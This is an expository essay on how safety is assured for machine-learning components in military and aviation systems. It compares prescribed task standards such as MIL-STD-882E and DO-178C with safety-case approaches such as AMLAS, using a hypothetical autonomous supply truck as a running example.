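Researchers have rarely checked whether independent reviews, stated defeaters and compulsory tasks prevent accidents, though each sounds as if it should. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor, although all three work at the University of York, the home of AMLAS. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, see little compelling evidence that software safety standards work either. They compare relying on an untested standard to running an experiment, one that is unplanned if nobody collects the data to judge it.

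### Why accident records cannot settle it

Fewer accidents would be the most direct evidence. Suppose an army runs two groups of supply trucks, one developed under MIL-STD-882E and the other with safety cases. The first group hits one person in every 100,000 encounters and the second hits one in every 200,000. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference with a standard statistical test, a researcher would need about 4.5 million encounters in each group, and the trucks would hit nearly 70 people in total. If each group has 20 trucks and every truck meets 50 people a day, this would take more than 12 years, and the developers would have retrained the detectors many times by then.

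Even if systems built under one approach were clearly safer, the approach might not be the cause. Graydon and Holloway point out that careful developers might both follow a standard and build safe systems, without the standard adding much. Supporters of safety cases often cite the British offshore oil industry, which had to adopt them after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. But Britain also gave the industry a new regulator and required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines, so any later fall in accidents could be due to the safety cases, the regulator, the valves or all three. Researchers have even less evidence for military machine learning systems, because few have been in service for long and their records are often classified.

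It is also unclear what it means for a standard to "work". Graydon and Holloway organised a workshop on the question and collected several possible meanings. A standard could limit the uncertainty about a safety claim, prevent particular mistakes, make developers more competent, or give officials the power to demand a safer design. MIL-STD-882E's rule on incomplete tasks could work by giving officials this power even if the tasks found few faults, because an official could refuse to accept a High risk until the developer improved the design.

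### Studies of assurance cases

NASA sponsored the main study of whether assurance cases (a broader term that includes safety cases) are effective. In *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill reviewed the literature and interviewed practitioners. They identified seven claims about assurance cases:

- They succeed where they are suitable.
- They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone.
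- They allocate responsibility better than earlier practice did.
- They organise information more effectively.
- They address modern certification problems.
- They offer an efficient route to certification.
- They provide a practical and robust way to establish due diligence.

None of these is a claim that assurance cases reduce accidents. The second comes closest, because a more comprehensive analysis should find more hazards. The first is almost impossible to refute, since a supporter can always reply that a failed assurance case was used where it was unsuitable.

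Many of the practitioners were positive about assurance cases, but this is weak evidence that the systems were safer. Habli and colleagues note that the results rest entirely on interviews and on literature that contains very little systematic testing. They add that writing safety cases would give engineers the impression that the cases were valuable even if they did no good. An earlier NASA report, by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015), describes twelve uses of assurance cases in various fields. It shows that developers can produce them for many kinds of system, but results from one field may not apply to another. *Ethical Assurance* (2021), which draws on work by Sujan and Habli, notes that industries develop safety cases in widely different ways.

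In 2013, Hawkins, Habli, Kelly and McDermid compared the two approaches more directly, using the software of an aircraft's wheel braking system. They described how a developer could write an assurance case for the software, and how the developer could gain assurance in it by following prescriptive guidelines. They found merits in both, and concluded that an argument has a crucial role in explaining how the evidence supports safety, even when a developer follows a prescriptive standard.

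Applying both approaches to one system avoids the differences between industries that make comparisons of accident records unreliable. However, the same four researchers worked out both versions, and they had long promoted safety arguments. They also did not count the faults each approach found or track how the brakes performed in service. The comparison is good evidence of what a reader would learn from each approach, but not of which would produce safer brakes.

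### Experiments on reviewers

A controlled experiment could at least show whether reviewers find more faults in a safety case or in a set of completed task records. Researchers could plant ten faults in the truck's documents, such as trials that included no one lying down. They would give each kind of record to half the reviewers and count the faults each group found.

If reviewers find 60 per cent of the faults in the safety case and 50 per cent in the task records, researchers would need nearly 400 judgements in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, even if every judgement were independent. At ten faults per reviewer, that is about 80 reviewers in total, all of whom should understand both safety engineering and neural networks.

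Graydon and Holloway explain why such experiments are hard to run. Students are easy to recruit but may not represent professional assessors, and professionals rarely have the time. A short example may also be too simple to represent a real safety case. Habli and colleagues list the lack of control studies among the obstacles to evaluating safety cases. Greenwell and colleagues' study of fallacies had no control group and did not test task records.

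Even a successful experiment would not account for the effort a safety case takes. Habli and colleagues think the right question is whether a safety case does more good than other safety work that would take the same effort. If the truck's developer spends 400 hours on an argument, one engineer could have used that time to run 4,800 more five-minute trials. Added to the original 3,000, and with no misses, these would support a miss rate below about one in 2,600 instead of one in 1,000. The argument would be a better use of the time than the trials if it revealed that nobody in the original trials was lying down, but a worse one if it only restated the test report.

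### The record of aviation software

The strongest record for prescribed tasks comes from civil aviation. Its software guidelines, DO-178C, set 71 objectives for the most critical software. Rushby reports in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015) that no serious incident on an airliner had been due to faulty software. Some had occurred because the software carried out faulty requirements, which DO-178C does not cover.

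Rushby nevertheless admits, in *Interpretation of Assurance Case Arguments*, that "we don't really know why DO-178C works". One possibility is that the guidelines contain a sound but unwritten argument. To explore this, he reconstructed the reasoning behind the reviews of high-level software requirements. Two of the objectives together establish that the software requirements include everything in the system requirements and nothing else. Five others seem to have a less direct purpose. For example, checking that each requirement is verifiable gives more confidence in the two main checks.

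If Rushby is right, the aviation record gives some support to both approaches, because the prescribed tasks would work for reasons that a safety case would state openly. But his reconstruction shows only that such an argument is possible. The record would look the same if it were due to experienced engineers, cautious designs or strict regulators. Several people at Graydon and Holloway's workshop thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without their standards.

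Rushby's account for SRI also gives a statistical explanation, based on the tenfold gain in expected safe use from being 90 per cent confident that software is fault-free. After each tenfold increase, engineers can repeat the calculation with the new experience. Starting from 1,000 hours without a failure, six repetitions would cover the roughly one billion hours that all aircraft of one type fly in their lifetimes. This explains how modest testing could be enough, but it assumes the 90 per cent confidence and does not show that completing the 71 objectives justifies it.

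The US Department of Defense could test its own standard, MIL-STD-882E, in a more limited way. John McDermid, one of the workshop's participants, proposed checking whether standards work better at higher levels of rigour. Researchers could compare the dangerous faults that users discover in software at criticality indices 1 and 3. If the additional tasks required at index 1 work, software at that level should have fewer such faults. But programs may give index 1 software to their best engineers, and users may report its faults more diligently, so the comparison would need care.

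### When completed tasks miss the danger

Supporters of prescribed tasks argue that the tasks guard against weak evidence because developers cannot choose to leave them out. Graydon and Holloway describe a model of how this could work, in which each task is a filter that catches some of the faults the others miss. If three independent reviews each catch 80 per cent of coding mistakes, fewer than one mistake in 100 gets past all three. But if all three compare the code with the same wrong requirement, none of them will catch that error.

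The Boeing 737 MAX airliner had this kind of fault. Two crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a function called MCAS forced the nose down soon after take-off. Boeing had added MCAS because the aircraft's new engines made the control column too easy to pull in some steep manoeuvres. MCAS was originally designed to activate only when both the acceleration and the angle between the wing and the oncoming air were high. Boeing later removed the acceleration condition so that MCAS would act in gentler manoeuvres. One faulty angle sensor could then activate it in routine flight, and Boeing had not told pilots how it worked.

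As far as Rushby knows, the software did exactly what its requirements specified. He blames the system's design and Boeing's poor application of ARP 4754A, the aviation guidelines for developing complex systems. The crashes therefore show that developers can do the software tasks correctly and still build an unsafe aircraft if the work that sets the requirements goes wrong. They do not show that an aircraft can be unsafe even when every required step is done properly.

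The truck's designers could make a similar mistake. Suppose drivers complain about stops for tall grass, so the designers change the requirement to let the detector overrule the scanner. A programmer implements the change correctly, and the new code passes review, traces to an approved requirement and achieves full MC/DC. But the scanner no longer serves as a backup when the detector misses a person. The control category should now be 1, but it will be corrected only if someone repeats the hazard analysis.

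MIL-STD-882E protects better than DO-178C against failures like the Boeing 737 MAX's, where flight control software relied on a single sensor. It requires hazard analysis, which DO-178C leaves to other documents, and a good analysis would examine what happens if one sensor is wrong. But developers are also expected to consider safety at system level under ARP 4754A, and that was not enough at Boeing. A safety case would have needed a reason for trusting a single sensor, which might have exposed the problem. It might also have contained a false reason that nobody checked, as the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft did.

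Task lists also encourage box-ticking, because they mostly require things an assessor can easily confirm. Graydon and Holloway observe that most requirements in software standards are only indirectly related to safety. An assessor can confirm that somebody reviewed the truck's requirements, but a signature doesn't show whether the reviewer spent an hour at a desk or a week with the base's mechanics. A developer who is paid for completed tasks has little reason to do the longer review. Vague wording and lenient assessors make the problem worse.

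Safety cases can also become a box-ticking exercise. A developer could fill in all six AMLAS patterns with text copied from an earlier project. A reviewer can reject that text for failing to support its claim, but a task record may not contain a claim to check.

### What happens under schedule pressure

Suppose the truck is two months late and the developer has to save time. The record shows some cuts much more clearly than others.

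| What the developer cuts | Task record under MIL-STD-882E | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| All the safety-specific tests | The task is incomplete, and at index 2 the recorded risk is Serious | A claim has no test evidence, which most reviewers would notice |
| The trials in low sun | The task may still count as complete | The claim still covers low sun, so a reviewer has to compare it with the list of trials |
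| Most of the time for reviewing requirements | The signature looks the same | The argument looks the same |
| The search for defeaters | No software task is missing | The case looks stronger because it lists fewer doubts |

Prescribed tasks work best for catching work that a developer has skipped entirely. Unless an official has waived the task, as the Pentagon's January 2026 order may allow, the record shows the omission without anyone having to judge an argument. Prescribed tasks are much worse for catching superficial work, because a short set of easy tests can produce the same entry in the record as a demanding set.

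With a safety case, an honest developer who has no time for trials in low sun can narrow the claim and keep the truck parked when the sun is low. The users get a less capable truck, but they know why. A less honest developer could keep the original claim and add a paragraph arguing that trials in cloud were harder. The paragraph would take an afternoon to write, and a reviewer would need to know about cameras to see what was wrong with it.

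No study has put both approaches under the same deadline, so claims about how they respond to schedule pressure are inferences from how they work. The closest evidence is *Safety Assurance of Aviation Systems* (Reinhardt, 2013), which reviewed past projects and found signs that weaknesses in assurance methods contributed to delays and to projects retaining risk. Gaps in evidence were a particular problem. Assurance problems can therefore create schedule pressure as well as be worsened by it. If a developer discovers a gap just before delivery, the official approving the system has to choose between delaying it and accepting the risk.

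### How far the findings apply to learned components

The aviation record provides little evidence about neural networks because it comes from a very cautious industry. Vidot and colleagues point out that some ordinary features of object-oriented programming never reached its safety-critical systems. Rushby adds that designers of conventional aircraft accept compromises to keep their systems predictable. Graydon and Holloway give an example of a useful rule that stopped applying. Banning most backward jumps may have prevented errors in assembly language, where programmers write individual processor instructions, but the ban has no meaning in most modern languages. MC/DC may likewise stop being useful when applied to neural networks.

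The record is still relevant to the conventional parts of the truck. Rushby suggests having an autonomous system's learned components only build a model of its surroundings, while conventional software decides what to do. On the truck, the detector would report where people are, and a readable program would decide when to brake. Engineers could then rely on established methods for the braking program and concentrate on checking whether the detector's model is right.

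Engineers could start by testing the detector on a simulated track where they already know everyone's position, and compare those positions with the ones the detector reports. They could add rain, glare or grass until the two no longer matched. They would learn more this way than by counting collisions, because a truck can fail to detect a person and still avoid hitting them by luck. Rushby calls the whole proposal highly speculative, and engineers would still have to show that the simulated rain resembles real rain.

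The possible benefits of safety cases depend less on readable code. Habli and colleagues suggest that writing a safety case may improve safety by making engineers understand their system better. An engineer who has to explain why 700 approaches represent a year on the base might watch how people use the tracks, whatever kind of software the truck has. If that is the main benefit, a tool that writes the argument automatically could save time but lose most of the value. But nobody can understand a large network as fully as a short program, so the benefit may be smaller for the detector than for the scanner.

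Armed forces could begin to compare the two approaches without waiting for accidents. For each fault in a learned component, a program could record whether it was found through a required task, a reviewer's question, a trial or a user in the field. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a trusted intermediary could combine and anonymise such records to make companies more willing to share them. If reviewers who questioned the argument kept finding faults that the completed tasks had missed, or the reverse, officials would have better evidence for deciding which work to require.

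## Can prescribed tasks and arguments be combined?

A contract could require both a fixed set of tasks and an argument. The tasks would set the minimum evidence that every developer must supply, even one with good reasons for leaving something out. In the argument, the developer would have to show that this evidence is enough for one particular use. For the truck, the tasks might include trials with dummies lying down, and the developer would explain in the argument why dummies on a test track are a fair substitute for mechanics under trailers.

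The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) already encourages American testers to add an argument. It covers military machines that act in the physical world without continuous human control. It presents assurance cases as a way to organise test results, lists AMLAS for learned components and advises developers to record defeaters. The guidebook is only guidance, and MIL-STD-882E still requires its own tasks. A program that follows both will have a task record and an argument, but no rule for resolving conflicts between them.

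### The Navy's proposal

In September 2024, researchers at the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific, a US Navy laboratory, proposed using AMLAS together with level-of-rigor tasks. One of them was Bruce Nagy, who wrote the fourteen tasks for machine learning. Lange, Coronado and colleagues (2024), in *Assurance in Context and Rigor for Employment of Autonomous Systems*, start from the commander, who decides whether to use a learned model in an operation. A model depends on the distribution of its training data and copes badly with novelty, so an argument that was sound at one base may not hold at the next. They want AMLAS and the task record to help answer three sets of questions:

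- **Context:** Does the new environment fall within the training data? If not, do other arguments allow for the difference, or could the staff collect more data to cover it?
- **Confidence:** Did the developer work with enough rigour for this mission? If not, would further steps or extra monitoring help?
- **The link between them:** Does weak rigour undermine any part of the AMLAS argument?

Lange and colleagues leave the last question open in their slides. The answer depends on which claim the missing work would have supported. At Nagy's second-highest level, a program can skip measuring how many training pictures show the most important features. That weakens the claim that the data is sufficient, but a large set of independent trials could still show that the detector works. At the lowest level, a program performs only the first four tasks, so it need not hide test pictures from the developers.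 If the developers trained on those pictures, the claim that the detector meets its requirement loses its main support. A reviewer can follow the diagram upward from a missing task to see which claims it affects.

The same diagram can help a commander who wants to send the truck to a base under snow. The developer's pictures cover only bare ground, short grass and long grass, so they no longer support the claim about the detector. The claim about the scanner fails if snow halves the truck's braking to 2 metres per second squared, because the truck would then need about 22 metres to stop from 30 kilometres an hour and the scanner's range is 20 metres. A limit of 20 kilometres an hour would cut the stopping distance to about 10 metres and restore that claim, provided the scanner works in snow.

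The detector would need new trials. If it missed no one in 300 approaches for each of the four postures, the developer could again claim 99 per cent. At five minutes each, the 1,200 approaches would take 100 hours. Until the trials were complete, the truck would depend on the scanner alone. If the scanner misses one person in 1,000, the truck could hit people a hundred times as often as its safety limit allows. A commander might still accept that for an urgent delivery along an empty road.

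CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a project description from a robotics consortium at the Naval Postgraduate School, gives a reason to provide this kind of information. Commanders remain responsible for what happens, so they will avoid even advanced systems they cannot trust. IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, adds that commanders also need assurance about situations unlike those tested before the system entered service. However, updating an argument for each new place could be slow. Lockheed Martin (2023) has suggested research into how to regenerate assurance cases automatically when the context changes and reuse evidence where two contexts are similar. For example, results from the truck's braking trials on dry gravel might apply at another gravel base, but not at the one under snow.

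Lange and colleagues do not report trying their combination on a real system, so it remains a plan.

### Objectives that leave the method open

A standard can also require outcomes instead of tasks. The SCSC's safety assurance objectives for autonomous systems (2022) list 44 outcomes at three levels and let developers choose how to achieve them.

| Level | Number | Example of an objective | What it could mean for the truck |
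|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 19 | The data captures the behaviour that the algorithm needs | The pictures include people lying down |
| Autonomy architecture | 11 | The system tolerates incorrect outputs | The scanner stops the truck when the detector misses someone |
| Platform | 14 | Safety does not place unreasonable demands on people | Nobody has to watch an empty track for eight hours in case the detector fails |

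Developers must supply evidence for each objective, or argue that it needs only superficial treatment in their case. SCSC keeps every objective for less critical systems but varies the effort. It illustrates this for the computation level with two sets of activities, called "Basic" and "Very High". For the data objective in the table, a developer at the Basic level records how the data relates to the operating conditions and checks some typical samples. At the Very High level, the developer also looks for outliers and checks that the data includes rare but important events. Only the Very High level calls for testing by an independent party.

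SCSC's example of a Basic component is one that a high-integrity system monitors. The truck's detector might count as Basic because of the scanner, and then none of the listed activities would require the developer to check for pictures of people lying down. Nagy's levels have the same weakness. SCSC partly addresses it by expecting developers to record the plausible techniques they did not use and justify leaving them out. SCSC is also less confident in these activity lists than in the objectives.

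SCSC compared its objectives with AMLAS stage by stage and found objectives related to the AMLAS work on data, training and testing. It did not try to match the parts of AMLAS that call for an argument, because it leaves the form of the argument to the developer. The objectives and AMLAS can therefore be combined fairly well. The truck's developer could use the objectives as a checklist of evidence and the AMLAS patterns to explain what the evidence supports. Some objectives, such as training the people who maintain the truck, would belong in the safety case for the whole vehicle.

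SCSC compared the objectives with another York guide and warned that a match between them does not guarantee sufficient evidence. In 2022, it also judged that the objectives were not yet "proven through use" and that in many cases nobody knew the best way to satisfy them. Further material followed in February 2024, but SCSC's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) still does not require developers to use a particular argument structure.

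### Overarching Properties and the runway trial

Civil aviation researchers are working on a form with far fewer fixed requirements. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA are considering it as a basis for approving software that existing guidelines do not suit, including learned components. Instead of meeting dozens of objectives, a developer would have to show that a product has three Overarching Properties:

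- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is a correct and complete account of what the stakeholders want.
- **Correctness:** the product behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

For the scanner's program, Innocuity might mean that a leftover test mode cannot release the brakes. An engineer could find that mode in the code, but nobody can reliably identify which parts of a neural network are not needed to meet the requirements.

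Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) tried out the approach in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a study by General Electric companies for the FAA. They invented a system that steers an aircraft towards the centre line of the runway after touchdown, and assigned it level A, the strictest of civil aviation's five assurance levels, because its failure could be catastrophic. Three cameras feed three separate units. In each unit, a filter rejects unusual images and a neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading. A flight management system combines the three estimates and sends commands to the autopilot.

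The network was an existing public one. Its creators trained it on about 179,000 flight simulator images, shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels, with roughly a quarter from each of four conditions. Its average squared error on test images was 3.7 in the afternoon, 3.2 in the morning, 2.7 under cloud and 15.7 at night. Checking only the balance of the training data would have revealed no problem. But the example requirements also set no limit on the error, so the night result neither passes nor fails. Somebody would have to decide how large an error is safe before these figures could be used in the argument.

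Paul and colleagues wrote an argument for each property as a main claim with a set of premises, and left developers to choose the evidence. They had to change their earlier arguments for the harder example. They added an assumption that image processing stays the same during development, testing and service. They also treated an ordinary wrong answer as a failure condition if it could endanger the aircraft, even though nobody expects a network to be right every time. Because the network cannot detect all its own mistakes, they allowed requirements on other parts of the system to deal with them.

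One such requirement is that the flight management system announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. This would not catch a mistake that all three networks share. If they learned from the same images, they might agree on a wrong position at night, much as the truck's scanner and detector might both miss someone in a rut. Paul and colleagues offer the redundancy as a simple illustration and acknowledge that it is hard to prove that a list of failure conditions is complete.

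The approach still uses prescribed tasks. Conventional software and hardware can follow existing aviation standards, while the learned component needs the new arguments. The developer must also write a plan as detailed as a traditional certification plan, with rigour to match the assurance level. Development and the final checks must use separate data. On the truck, this would mean the usual code analysis for the scanner's program and an argument for the detector.

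Paul and colleagues concluded that the approach is promising but did not assemble the evidence for a complete argument. They left open how to estimate a network's probability of failure, how to test whether data represents a complex environment, and how to detect failures in service. The trial shows that engineers can write this kind of argument for a highly critical system, but not that doing so would reveal whether the system is dangerous. SCSC's objectives give an assessor more to check, including hardware, maintenance and attacks. The three properties leave more to the developer's plan, so they depend more on whoever approves it.

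### A combined contract for the truck

Suppose the truck's designers have mounted the scanner lower, and the developer claims that it now misses at most one in 1,000 of the people the detector misses, including those lying down. The detector may then miss one person in 100. A combined contract could prescribe five tasks.

| Fixed task | Minimum | Claim that it supports | Who may challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
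| Analyse hazards for the detector and scanner together | Covers anything that could blind both | Both systems have the right requirements | Drivers and mechanics from the base |
| Count the training pictures and check their labels | All 36 combinations of posture, light and ground | The data is sufficient | A data specialist from outside the project |
| Run trials that the developers have not seen | An upper 95 per cent limit below 1 per cent for each posture | The detector meets its requirement | A separate team with its own trials |
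| Analyse the scanner's code and test it to MC/DC | No unresolved faults | The program brakes when it should | A government software reviewer |
| Test the scanner where the detector has failed | 3,000 runs without a miss | The scanner catches 999 in 1,000 of the people whom the detector misses | The separate team |

Meeting one of these minimums does not prove the claim beside it. For the third task, the argument still needs an explanation of why the trials resemble a year on the base, with its uniforms, weather and places where people kneel or lie down. The challengers could enter objections in the hazard tracking system that MIL-STD-882E already requires. The developer would answer them, but only an independent assessor could close them. The official would have to see any open objections before accepting the risk.

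The contract also specifies which miss rate to use. The detector that missed 5 of 700 people lying down fails because the upper confidence limit on its miss rate, 1.5 per cent, is too high. Suppose it passes for each of the other three postures, with 700 approaches per posture. The developer then adds more pictures of people lying down and retrains the network.

Retraining changes the weights, so the earlier results no longer apply to the detector, even for the three postures it passed. The scanner's 3,000 runs are also in doubt, because the new detector may miss different people. Retraining does not invalidate the braking trials, the analysis of the scanner's code or the check that the two systems have separate power supplies.

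Repeating all 2,800 approaches would take about 233 hours. If the trials used dummies and the detector was disconnected from the brakes, each recording shows a complete approach. The developer could then have an independent tester replay the 2,100 recordings for the first three postures through the new network on the truck's own computer. The tester would run only 700 new approaches, with dummies lying down, which would take about 58 hours. These approaches must be new because the developers studied the earlier failures. The argument would have to justify using recordings in place of live trials, and the separate team could object, for example if the developers had already seen some of the recordings.

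An update to a truck in service could follow the same rule. The contract could treat any evidence that the update invalidates as an incomplete task, so at index 2 the risk would go back on the record as Serious until the developer replaced that evidence. The base could keep using the old version in the meantime.

### Cost, targets and reviewers

The most obvious objection to combining them is the extra work for the developer. The Department of Defense acknowledges that assurance cases take time and resources and can become hard to manage. On the truck, the detector and scanner trials would take about 483 hours, and a 400-hour argument would add more than 80 per cent to that. Some of the work would overlap, since AMLAS and the tasks need much of the same data and many of the same tests. The argument could also save time later if it justifies replaying recordings, which would avoid 175 hours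 of live trials at each retraining. After three retrainings, it would have saved more time than it took. For a component that never changes or cannot seriously hurt anyone, it might never save that much.

A developer who keeps retraining and retesting the detector to reach the minimum may eventually pass by luck. The contract should therefore require a report of every attempt, and the developer should explain in the argument why the last version is better than the others.

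Minimum requirements borrowed from another standard also need an explanation. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* acknowledges that the two standards' risk levels do not directly align. A measure adequate for a family car might be too weak for a truck that drives among soldiers lying in the grass.

The shortage of people who can judge arguments is harder to solve. According to an NDIA presentation on NASA's study of assurance cases, the rigour such cases often need makes them less accessible. Using both prescribed tasks and arguments would let ordinary safety staff confirm that the 36 combinations are present and that the upper limit is below 1 per cent. The few experts could then concentrate on whether the trials represent the base and whether the scanner and detector fail together. But a program would also need experts to set sensible minimums, and a busy official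 could use the pass marks as an excuse not to consult them again.

### When the tasks and the argument disagree

Suppose the truck passes every task, and then the separate team finds that the detector overlooks anyone in a new camouflage poncho. The claim about the detector is false for people in ponchos, even if the record is complete. MIL-STD-882E allows engineers to rate the risk of such a defect, but it has no rule for an argument that fails without a defect in the detector, for example because nobody can explain why the trials represent the base. The contract would have to supply that rule. It could treat the unanswered objection as an open hazard and require the developer to fix the problem, narrow the permitted use or ask the official to accept the risk formally.

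Conversely, on a truck without a scanner, the developer might have a strong argument from years of varied trials, but the risk would still be recorded as High because nobody can complete the code walk-through. The official could accept the risk with the argument attached, or the buyer and developer could agree in advance to replace the walk-through with tasks for examining the data and the trained network. If they wait until the walk-through has failed, the replacement will look like an excuse, and they will be tempted to choose tasks that the detector has already passed.

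Combining tasks and arguments is most dangerous if either can substitute for the other. A program manager under pressure could cite the completed tasks when the argument fails, and the argument when a task is missing. To prevent this, the contract should require both for approval unless the shortfall is formally accepted. The developer of the truck with no scanner would then have to admit the missing walk-through even with an excellent argument, and the developer whose detector overlooks ponchos could not rely on a perfect task record.
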